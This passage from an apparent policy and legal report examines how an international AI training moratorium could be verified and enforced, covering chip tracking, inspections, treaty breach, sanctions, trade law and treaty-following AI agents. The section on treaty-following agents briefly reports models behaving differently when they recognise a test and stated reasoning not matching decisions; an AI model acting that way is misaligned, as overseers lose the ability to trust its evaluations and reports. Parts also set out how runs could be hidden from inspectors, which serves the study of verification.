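To raise it to 95%, they would have to come about every ten days, or more often than every two days for a five-day run. The draft's ceiling for post-training is only 10²³ FLOP, so the times in the table would be a tenth as long. Large sites therefore need continuous monitoring. Visits are better suited to small declared sites, where a forbidden run would take months or years.

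The IAEA likewise bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion of nuclear material on how long a state would need to make a bomb from it. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium.

By the same arithmetic, inspectors could reach a hidden site too late to stop some training runs. If the Council waited five days for an explanation and then ordered an inspection, inspectors would enter on the sixth day at the earliest. They would be in time to interrupt a 29-day run if the suspicion arose early enough, but a cluster of a thousand B200s could already have finished its run.

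### Which methods are ready?

Governments could set up a register and count chips with existing technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that governments could do both in less than a year, and could have joint control of data centre gates and perimeters in less than two. They would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. A handful of companies make the chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of those are likely to house AI chips.

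Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in a chip's reply limits how far it can be from the server. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take two to four years to develop, mainly because a chip's owner might tamper with it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such security features and still thought that two to five years was the most relevant estimate.

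Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is computing. One way is for the operator to log every job, so that inspectors can repeat parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. This could be very accurate, but it requires access to the code and the model's parameters, which in a tense period might be among a government's most sensitive secrets. Nobody has yet built a data centre that the American and Chinese governments would both trust with such secrets.

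Inspectors could check compliance less intrusively by examining the connections between chips, without reading any code. With current methods, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. To hinder large training runs, an operator could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only slow connections between the groups. Inspectors would use cameras and physical checks to confirm that nobody had changed the connections. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if states need verification soon. They warn that the limits could hamper permitted services that handle images or video, and that new training methods might need less communication between chips.

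Whatever method they use, inspectors have to account for nearly all of a facility's work. A facility running 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 9.6% of that total. If inspectors could explain 90% of the month's work, the remaining 10% would be just enough to hide the run. Spread over a year, the same run would take up only 0.8% of the facility's time, so inspectors have to add up unexplained hours from month to month.

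*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines the methods into six "layers". Its lead author is Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND, not the James Baker cited earlier. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

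They want several layers because one may expose a violation that another misses. Suppose each layer had a 40% chance of exposing a violation and the layers failed independently. The chance that at least one of six layers would expose it is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. With only the three layers that rely on people, the chance is about 78%. In practice, failures would often coincide, because a state able to silence its engineers could probably also mislead an interviewer.

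According to Baker and colleagues, the verification layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their working paper, which had not been peer-reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Their cautiously optimistic conclusions therefore apply to a treaty that limits the largest runs, and are poor evidence that anyone could enforce a limit of 16 chips.

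### Checking what researchers do

The 2025 drafts also restrict research into better algorithms, which is harder to observe than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to find about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. The draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

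He lists 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblower rewards, auditors working full-time inside AI companies, and automated review of the companies' code. One of the more promising is to check every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a better algorithm using only a few chips, but it would be caught if it tried to use the algorithm on a large declared cluster.

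Scher is also hopeful because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and because most people obey the criminal law. He informally estimates that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it assumes that humans do the research. If AI systems could do it instead, a secret project would need computers but few people who might reveal it. He considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and remains uncertain how easily states could verify the restrictions.

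Some of the 28 mechanisms would be very intrusive. Employers would have to run monitoring software under inspectors' supervision, and researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. A treaty that limited only training would avoid most of this intrusion, but better algorithms would then make the limit less effective sooner.

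### How much must inspectors see?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than scientific ones. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

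Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects a similar but worse dispute over AI. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do secret work. Fearing this, the inspected state restricts access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which revives the fear of spying. Better AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data, including data inspectors collected years earlier.

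Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They claim that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and that verification has historically succeeded under these conditions. This may be true of a dedicated state project in its own buildings, but it is less convincing for commercial data centres, where, as Daley notes, the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

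Daley proposes monitoring that shows whether a state is complying and reveals as little else as possible, with a record that lets the inspected state check what inspectors learned. He doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this against a hostile government. Checking the limits on connections between chips comes fairly close to this goal, since inspectors look at cables rather than code. Daley also proposes that experts from both sides test the methods together before governments take firm positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

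### Four models of inspection

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which monitors it with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Before 1991 the agency concentrated on what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. In response, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, but states may choose whether to accept it. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily and at sites they select. They include the United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, so both would have to accept far more inspection under a moratorium than they do under the nuclear system.

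Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China and the United States both accept routine inspections of declared sites. The convention also lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The host must give some access within about five days of the first notice, but it may use "managed access", for instance by covering equipment and logging off computers unrelated to the suspicion. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty should therefore not rely on governments to make such accusations often.

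The American and Russian nuclear treaties relied on reciprocal inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory and could weigh or X-ray certain vehicles, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. These visits continued only as long as both governments wanted them. They stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

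The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. States negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Part of the reason, according to Daley, is that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. AI data centres raise a similar problem, although they are much larger and easier to find than a laboratory.

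| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | US–Russian treaties | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors check** | Declared nuclear material, and signs of undeclared work where a state accepts the Additional Protocol | Declared sites, and any other site on challenge | Declared missiles, bombers and bases | Nothing |
| **Access to suspicious sites** | Short notice under the Additional Protocol | Any site, but nobody has used the right | Generally none beyond the agreed sites | None without the host's consent |
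| **Who judges a breach** | A board of 35 states | An elected council and the conference of parties | Each side for itself | Nobody routinely; the Security Council can investigate |
| **Main drawback for AI** | Nuclear powers choose their own sites | States avoid making accusations | Either side can end access | Cheating is very hard to expose |

The best model for declared data centres is probably the IAEA's continuous monitoring combined with the reciprocity of the treaties between the United States and Russia. For hidden sites, negotiators have little choice but to borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and make them easier to use, perhaps by letting the new treaty's technical staff request them so that no government has to make the accusation.

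### Entering private and military premises

A state that joins a treaty with inspection clauses consents in advance to visits on its territory. If it later refuses an inspector, it breaks the treaty, but the inspector still can't enter by force. Baker and colleagues note that parties could define refusal as a breach and presume that the state is hiding something.

Even if a state consents to inspections, its own constitution may limit them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing business whose owner had turned them away. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the government has to show only that it chose the business under a reasonable general plan, not that the owner probably broke the law. Routine visits to data centres would fit this rule. The Court has let inspectors enter without a warrant in a few closely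 regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, but in 2015 it refused to add hotels, so Congress should not count on an exception for AI companies.

Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with American law. Under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause. If the suspicion came from Chinese intelligence, the judge might have to assess, within the 24 hours that the AI draft allows, evidence that the Chinese government did not want to reveal. Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. In the United States, this could add a safeguard but could not replace the American judge. Researchers could also refuse to give interviewers answers that might incriminate them.

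The 1998 act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not permit this, so a refusal could put the United States in breach. If Congress copied the clause into an AI act, China would presumably demand the same freedom, and both countries could close their military data centres to inspectors. As a compromise, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Intelligence agencies might accept that, but the other country would then depend on the technical methods that are least ready.

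Inspections could expose a company's trade secrets. Under the AI draft, inspectors who review training code and data may not take data away, but they could still disclose what they remember. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company that submits information knowing the government may disclose it has a much weaker claim. Congress should therefore specify in advance what inspectors may see and who pays for a leak, particularly if the treaty makes inspectors immune from lawsuits.

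### Intelligence services and whistleblowers

Arms control treaties since 1972 have protected "national technical means", chiefly satellites, by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's. The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps this rule but extends the definition to cyber and signals intelligence. A data centre that blocked a foreign intelligence service from breaking into its network might then be interfering with verification. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, which may exclude hacking, but states disagree about when hacking is unlawful. Negotiators could avoid the problem by protecting satellites and agreed sensors without granting a right to break into computers.

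General international law does not stop a government from using what it learns by spying, though the spying itself may be unlawful. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain had collected evidence by sweeping mines from Albanian waters without permission. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the evidence. A government that discovered a secret cluster by unlawful means could probably use the information, although it might stay silent rather than reveal its source.

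Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites can't detect. The AI draft forbids retaliation, voids confidentiality agreements when they would prevent a report, and requires parties to offer informants and their families asylum or similar protection. Scher would add rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

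These promises need domestic laws behind them. An American engineer who gave classified information to a foreign inspector could go to prison under existing law, and China's laws on state secrets are at least as strict. Each country would have to create an explicit exception for reports to the treaty body. Asylum isn't automatic either, because the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion, and a government would say it was merely prosecuting someone for revealing secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that states may need a supplementary agreement. A 1949 law already allows the United States to admit up to 100 people a year, with their families, for intelligence reasons.

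Even with good whistleblower laws, a Chinese engineer who reported a violation would take an enormous risk, and an American with a security clearance would take a considerable one. The laws would best protect people who were already abroad, or whose employer was cheating without the government's knowledge.

### Who decides that there was a breach?

Evidence of a violation is rarely complete, so it matters who evaluates it and how quickly. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. A process that takes three years could not stop a training run that takes a month. Daley notes that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

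The draft by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines, but its voting rule has a serious flaw. Because the Council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus, either could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, and probably a finding against itself. Changing the voting rule can't make a two-member Council impartial, because without the accused state's vote the accuser would decide alone.

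Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could use the same rule with a larger council, or give the decision to a small panel of experts whom both powers had approved in advance. Governments would probably accept either arrangement more readily for inspections than for findings of breach, which have heavier consequences.

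If a moratorium treaty gives nobody the power to rule on violations, each state judges for itself and risks being wrong. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. That treaty's joint commission could discuss the dispute but not rule on it, and the dispute was still unresolved when the treaty ended in 2019.

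A state that took an alleged violation to court would have to prove it. In *Corfu Channel* the ICJ accepted that states rarely have direct evidence of what happens on another state's territory, and allowed them to rely on circumstantial evidence that leaves no room for reasonable doubt. High power use at an undeclared building would hardly meet that standard by itself, but chip purchases, an informant's account and a refusal to admit inspectors might together be enough. The treaty could make proof easier by presuming that any undeclared cluster above a certain size is a violation unless its government shows otherwise, but a state would accept this only if it trusted whoever applied the presumption.

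## What could be done about a state that breaks the treaty or never joins?

The other parties could demand that a violator stop, suspend parts of the treaty towards it, and cut off its trade and its supply of chips. They would have fewer lawful options against a state that never joined, because it would not have broken any promise. International lawyers have published very little on enforcing a moratorium, so the answer comes mostly from the general law of treaties and of state responsibility.

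### A party hosts a forbidden run

Suppose inspectors establish that a company in a member country has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The company's violation does not automatically mean that the state has broken the treaty. Each party promises not to permit such runs and must report and halt any it discovers. A government that promptly did both could argue that it had not permitted the run.

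That defence would fail if the government knew about the run, or kept the finished model for its own use. In 1980 the ICJ ruled on militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It held that Iran had failed to protect the embassy, although the initial attack was not Iran's own act, and that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it.

Under the draft, the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Because the United States and China can each block the Council, this procedure could work against a training run in Brazil but probably not against one in either of those two countries.

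General international law also requires a state in breach to stop and to make full reparation, which means restoring the earlier situation where that is possible. For a trained model, this would mean deleting every copy of its parameters. Nobody could be sure that every copy had been deleted, so the other parties would have good reason to ask for the chips as well.

### Why suspending the treaty could backfire

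Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets parties respond to a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A run at three times the limit would almost certainly qualify, while registering a few chips a week late would not. In a treaty with many parties, the article gives the others several options:

- All of them together may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator or entirely.
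- A party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone, if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a moratorium would fit well.

A state that wants to end a treaty because another state has broken it must give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, and must wait until the breach has happened. In May 1992 Hungary ended a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams in the Danube because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The ICJ later ruled that Hungary had acted too early, because the breach was the diversion itself, which began only that October. This is less of a problem under the AI draft, because an undeclared cluster is a breach even before anyone trains a model on it.

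The trouble is what suspension would achieve. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can raise their own tariffs and hurt its exporters. If a country breaks a training moratorium and its partners start training too, they add to the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each project to build superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. One violator creates a 5% risk. If four other states respond with projects of their own, the risk becomes

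1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The threat of suspending the treaty might still deter a violation. But a government that believes that training large AI models is dangerous would be reluctant to carry out the threat, and a rival would know this.

The United States has used both approaches in arms control with Russia. In February 2019 it suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty over Russia's banned missile, and Russia immediately did the same. The treaty ended that August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile of the kind it had banned. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States withheld data and notifications that it owed Russia under the treaty, but both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. The American response in 2023 is the better model for AI.

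Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty set its own rules on breach. The drafters of a moratorium could therefore provide that one party's violation does not release the others from the training limit, but lets them withhold chips, information, payments and votes. Even without such a clause, Article 72 bars states that have suspended a treaty from obstructing its return to operation. A state that used a suspension to build superintelligence, or to publish a very dangerous model, would arguably violate that duty. However, no court has applied the rule to anything similar, and a government that expected its rival to win the race would probably withdraw from the treaty rather than suspend it.

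### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state may take to make a violator comply. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but which courts give a lot of weight. The injured state must first offer to negotiate and call on the violator to stop, although it may take urgent steps sooner. Its response must be proportionate, respect fundamental human rights, and be reversible as far as possible. It must end when the violator complies.

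Under the Commission's articles, every party to a moratorium would probably count as injured, so each could respond by, for example, freezing some of the violator's assets or stopping its airlines from landing. The response must be proportionate but need not match the injury exactly. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to smaller planes in London on its flights to Paris, and the United States moved to bar Air France from flying between Paris and Los Angeles. Arbitrators found the American response not clearly disproportionate, although it might have cost Air France more than the French action cost Pan Am.

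However, countermeasures can't justify resuming training. They let a state break only obligations it owes to the violator, and each party owes it to all the others not to train large models. If the United States trained a forbidden model in response to a Chinese one, it would also break its obligations to France and India, which had not violated the treaty.

A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, because they are unlawful if the other state did not carry out a forbidden training run. Since evidence about training will often be incomplete, a careful government would begin with steps it can undo, such as holding back a shipment of chips.

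### Sanctions and the Security Council

Many sanctions don't need this justification, because no rule forbids them. A state may normally refuse visas, end aid or recall its ambassador whenever it likes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states should normally try visa bans, trade and asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force.

Sanctions would be least effective against the United States and China, the two states where they matter most. Each is a major trading partner of the other and could retaliate. Concern for its reputation might keep either government from small violations, but would do little to deter a government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive lead.

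The Security Council could make sanctions compulsory, but the United States or China could veto any sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions. The Council can also be slow to act against other states. It first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, fifteen months after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance.

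When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under a 2015 nuclear agreement, it made sure that no permanent member could veto their return. If another participant in the agreement complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

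The Council could similarly endorse a moratorium and decide in advance that a violator would lose access to AI chips unless the Council voted otherwise. The United States and China would have to accept this when the treaty began, before either knew which of them might be accused, so their willingness to accept it would be a good test of whether they meant to comply.

Penalties could also be built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests withdrawing licences that chips need to operate, or having chips deactivate when they exceed a compute limit. A state that accepted such hardware under the treaty would have consented to the shutdown, so the other parties would not need to justify it as a countermeasure. The treaty would have to specify who may switch off a country's chips and what happens after a mistake, since the same chips might run a hospital's software.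 In late 2025, the necessary security features were still years from being ready.

### Taking the violator to court

Negotiators could include a clause in the treaty giving the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such clause and leaves disputes to the Council. With one, any party could sue without showing that the breach had harmed it in particular. The ICJ accepted this in 2012 in Belgium's case against Senegal for failing to prosecute the former dictator of Chad under the Convention against Torture.

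The ICJ can issue orders quickly, but it cannot enforce them. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that evening. The Court later held that such orders are binding. A state that wins its case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but any permanent member can veto enforcement. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986 over American support for armed rebels, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

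A ruling would still be useful because it would settle whether a state had violated the treaty, making countermeasures much safer for other states. A small standing panel of arbitrators, with technical staff and required to rule within days, would probably suit a moratorium better than the ICJ.

### A state that never joined

A non-party that hosts the same run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks no treaty, and other states have no treaty obligations toward it that they could suspend in response. They could take countermeasures only if it had violated some other duty, such as the customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad, and they would struggle to show that hosting a training run was enough to violate such a duty.

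The parties can still restrict what they sell to such a state. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries. *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal study, however, treats export controls as economic coercion and considers the harm they do to third countries.

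A post by MIRI's technical governance team lists ways a non-party could undermine a moratorium. It could build superintelligence itself, host secret projects for parties, or attract researchers whose work had become illegal at home. Its companies could also undercut competitors that have to pay for inspections. The team proposes denying non-parties AI chips and the machines that make them, banning imports of their AI services, and offering computing time to states that join. It expects a non-party's existing chips to wear out or become obsolete.

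These measures depend on who is outside. If the United States, China and their close allies all belong, MIRI thinks it virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and this seems right for at least the next few years. Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Suppose a non-party has a tenth of the chips it would need for a dangerous run. If the compute needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, the state would have enough after

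log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

MIRI expects a state with few chips to need much longer, because it would have to make most of the discoveries alone. That is plausible if the research ban works in other states.

To stop experts from helping with prohibited research, the draft forbids parties to fund it, teach it or otherwise assist it, and MIRI would apply this ban to parties' citizens abroad too. International law generally lets a state regulate its own citizens wherever they are. Preventing researchers from emigrating would be harder to justify, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country. A state may restrict that right for national security, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

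### Who may buy chips, and who may sell AI?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a separate agreement on chips. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. But suppliers can waive such conditions. India never joined the NPT, and suppliers tightened their rules after its 1974 nuclear test, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their usual requirement of full inspections.

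Existing export control groups would be a poor forum for the agreement. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes them as informal groups that operate by consensus. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, does not include China but does include Russia, which could block a new rule on chips.

Countries can also apply pressure through their imports. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Members could then refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chain. American aviation authorities similarly rate how well each foreign government supervises its airlines, and do not let a poorly rated country's airlines add flights to the United States.

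Products designed with AI would be harder to identify than aircraft, though, because AI may have helped to design almost any product. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. Members could much more easily apply a rule that covered only AI models and services.

Other countries could put pressure on developers by restricting access to their markets, even if the United States never joined. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept independent audits and testing before deployment. These countries could also require proof that a developer had stayed under a training limit. Companies would weigh the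 lost sales against what a larger model might earn, and a developer backed by its own government might not be deterred.

### Would world trade law allow it?

Most countries that might stay outside a moratorium belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main treaty on goods, the GATT, forbids most bans on imports and exports and requires members to treat each other equally. Banning chip exports to some members but not others would violate both rules unless an exception applied. A similar treaty covers services, but its obligations vary by country.

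Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or supplies for armed forces, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that panels could decide whether an emergency existed, and it accepted Russia's defence of its limits on Ukrainian trade. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that a worldwide glut of steel was such an emergency. The United States maintains that each country is the sole judge of its own security.

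A general fear of superintelligence is an awkward basis for the defence because, like the steel glut, it is a worldwide problem and not a crisis with a particular country. The defence would be much stronger once a non-party had started a dangerous project and its neighbours had reacted. Chip bans could also rely on the clause about supplies for armed forces, but that clause would do little to justify a ban on a foreign chatbot. If the Security Council ordered the restrictions, another part of Article XXI would protect them. This is the safest route, provided no permanent member vetoes the order.

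The parties could instead rely on the GATT's general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect human life if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The United States invoked a related exception to defend its ban on shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. It lost in 1998, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. It won in 2001, after it had made a real effort to reach an agreement and had begun to accept other methods that worked equally well. The parties to a moratorium should therefore offer talks to every non-party first, and exempt any country that enforces an equivalent limit without joining.

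They could also ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 it granted one to countries in the Kimberley Process, a scheme against diamonds that finance rebel groups, so that they could trade rough diamonds only with other participants. But WTO members prefer to decide by consensus, so a country whose economy depended on AI could obstruct the waiver.

In practice, a government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing and carry on as before, because the WTO's appeal body lacks enough members to hear cases. WITA's *A Middle Power Agenda for the Global Trading System* reports that a substitute arrangement for appeals now covers most of world trade but does not include the United States. Trade law would therefore restrain the European Union and China, which take part in the arrangement, more than it would restrain the United States.

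### Lessons from the International Criminal Court

These measures all put pressure on governments, but companies would do most of the forbidden training. Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University's law college, argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that lawyers should therefore look beyond the weapons inspectorates to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. He worries most about a company that breaks the rules in one country and profits from the resulting model in another. No single regulator could review everything such a company does abroad, so he wants some international oversight and a penalty for violations.

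He draws three lessons from the ICC. One is complementarity, the rule that the court takes a case only if no state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Under a moratorium, an international body could let a developer's own government handle a violation and step in only if that government was unwilling or unable to act, which would include holding a show trial that ended in a token fine.

Investigators would also need help from other states, since a forbidden training run may be spread over several countries. Part 9 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires similar cooperation by obliging its parties to arrest suspects and hand over evidence. The ICC's experience is discouraging, since several parties have hosted leaders whom the court wanted and let them leave, as Mongolia did with Vladimir Putin in September 2024.

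Pearce warns that any AI treaty will face arguments about sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy. For years nearly all of the International Criminal Court's defendants were African, and the court lost a lot of support in Africa as a result. The United States, China and Russia have never joined it, and in 2025 the American government imposed sanctions on several of its judges. An AI court without the United States and China would have even less to do, because most developers of large models are in those two countries.

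Pearce acknowledges that the ICC tries people, not companies, that critics fault its performance even on its own task, and that many would consider the crimes it tries far worse than training an oversized model. He thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

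The rule that only individuals can be prosecuted is the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. In 2016 a UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon convicted a media company of contempt and fined it €6,000. Slowness is harder to overcome, since the ICC opened in 2002 and reached its first conviction in 2012.

States could deal with Pearce's main worry without a new court. In the United States, the Lacey Act bans trade in timber cut in violation of another country's laws. Each party to a moratorium could likewise ban the sale and use of any model trained in violation of the treaty, wherever the training took place. Customs officers can't tell how a model was trained by inspecting it, so national courts would need a shared list of offending models. A complementarity rule would be a sensible way to decide who compiles the list.

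### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes another approach, which would prevent some violations. States would design their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to follow instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant treaty provisions, interpret them and, if necessary, consult rulings by the treaty's arbitrators. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

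If an official told a treaty-following agent to schedule a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a government data centre, the agent would decline. Such agents could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, because each government would have some assurance about how the other's agents would behave. They would also help a government that wants to comply, since an agent that pursues only its employer's interests might break a treaty without orders, and foreign governments would assume the violation was deliberate.

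The paper draws on some encouraging evidence of AI models' legal ability. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, and judges gave them average to superior marks, some of them nearly perfect. But Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law and then fail to use it. In other experiments, models behaved differently when they recognised a test. An agent's written reasoning may also not be what produces its decision, so reading it would not prove that the agent applies the treaty properly.

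Disagreement is likely on hard questions. For example, the 2025 drafts do not make clear whether the computation that generates practice attempts in reinforcement learning counts towards the limit. The paper acknowledges that an American agent and a Chinese agent could each choose the reading that suited its own government. The treaty would need arbitrators whose interpretation bound both sides.

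The proposal covers agents that states deploy, not private ones, which is a serious gap for a moratorium because companies do most of the training. A government could require its companies to use treaty-following agents, but engineers could still start a training run by hand, or divide it among several agents so that none could detect its full size. Inspectors would also have to confirm that each government was running the agreed version of the agents, and in a military data centre this could be as intrusive as checking the training itself.

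The proposal also assumes that developers can make an AI system reliably obey a rule, even against its owner's wishes. Many people support a moratorium because nobody can yet do this with very capable systems. It may be easier with the weaker models that a moratorium would leave in use, and states could test this on agents that handle export licences before trusting any with a data centre.

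## Could force lawfully be used to stop a forbidden training run?

A state that ignores sanctions could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. In that case, the 2025 drafts allow other parties to sabotage the run or bomb the data centre. Under the UN Charter, bombing a data centre in a country that never joined the treaty would almost certainly be unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation. The law is less clear about a country that accepted such enforcement in advance, and about cyber sabotage that causes no physical damage.

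Lawyers have written very little about attacks on AI development. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 blog post by Future of Citizenship, discusses the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. Older articles on AI and self-defence mostly concern AI used by armies or armed groups, so most of the analysis here applies general law.

### What the drafts allow

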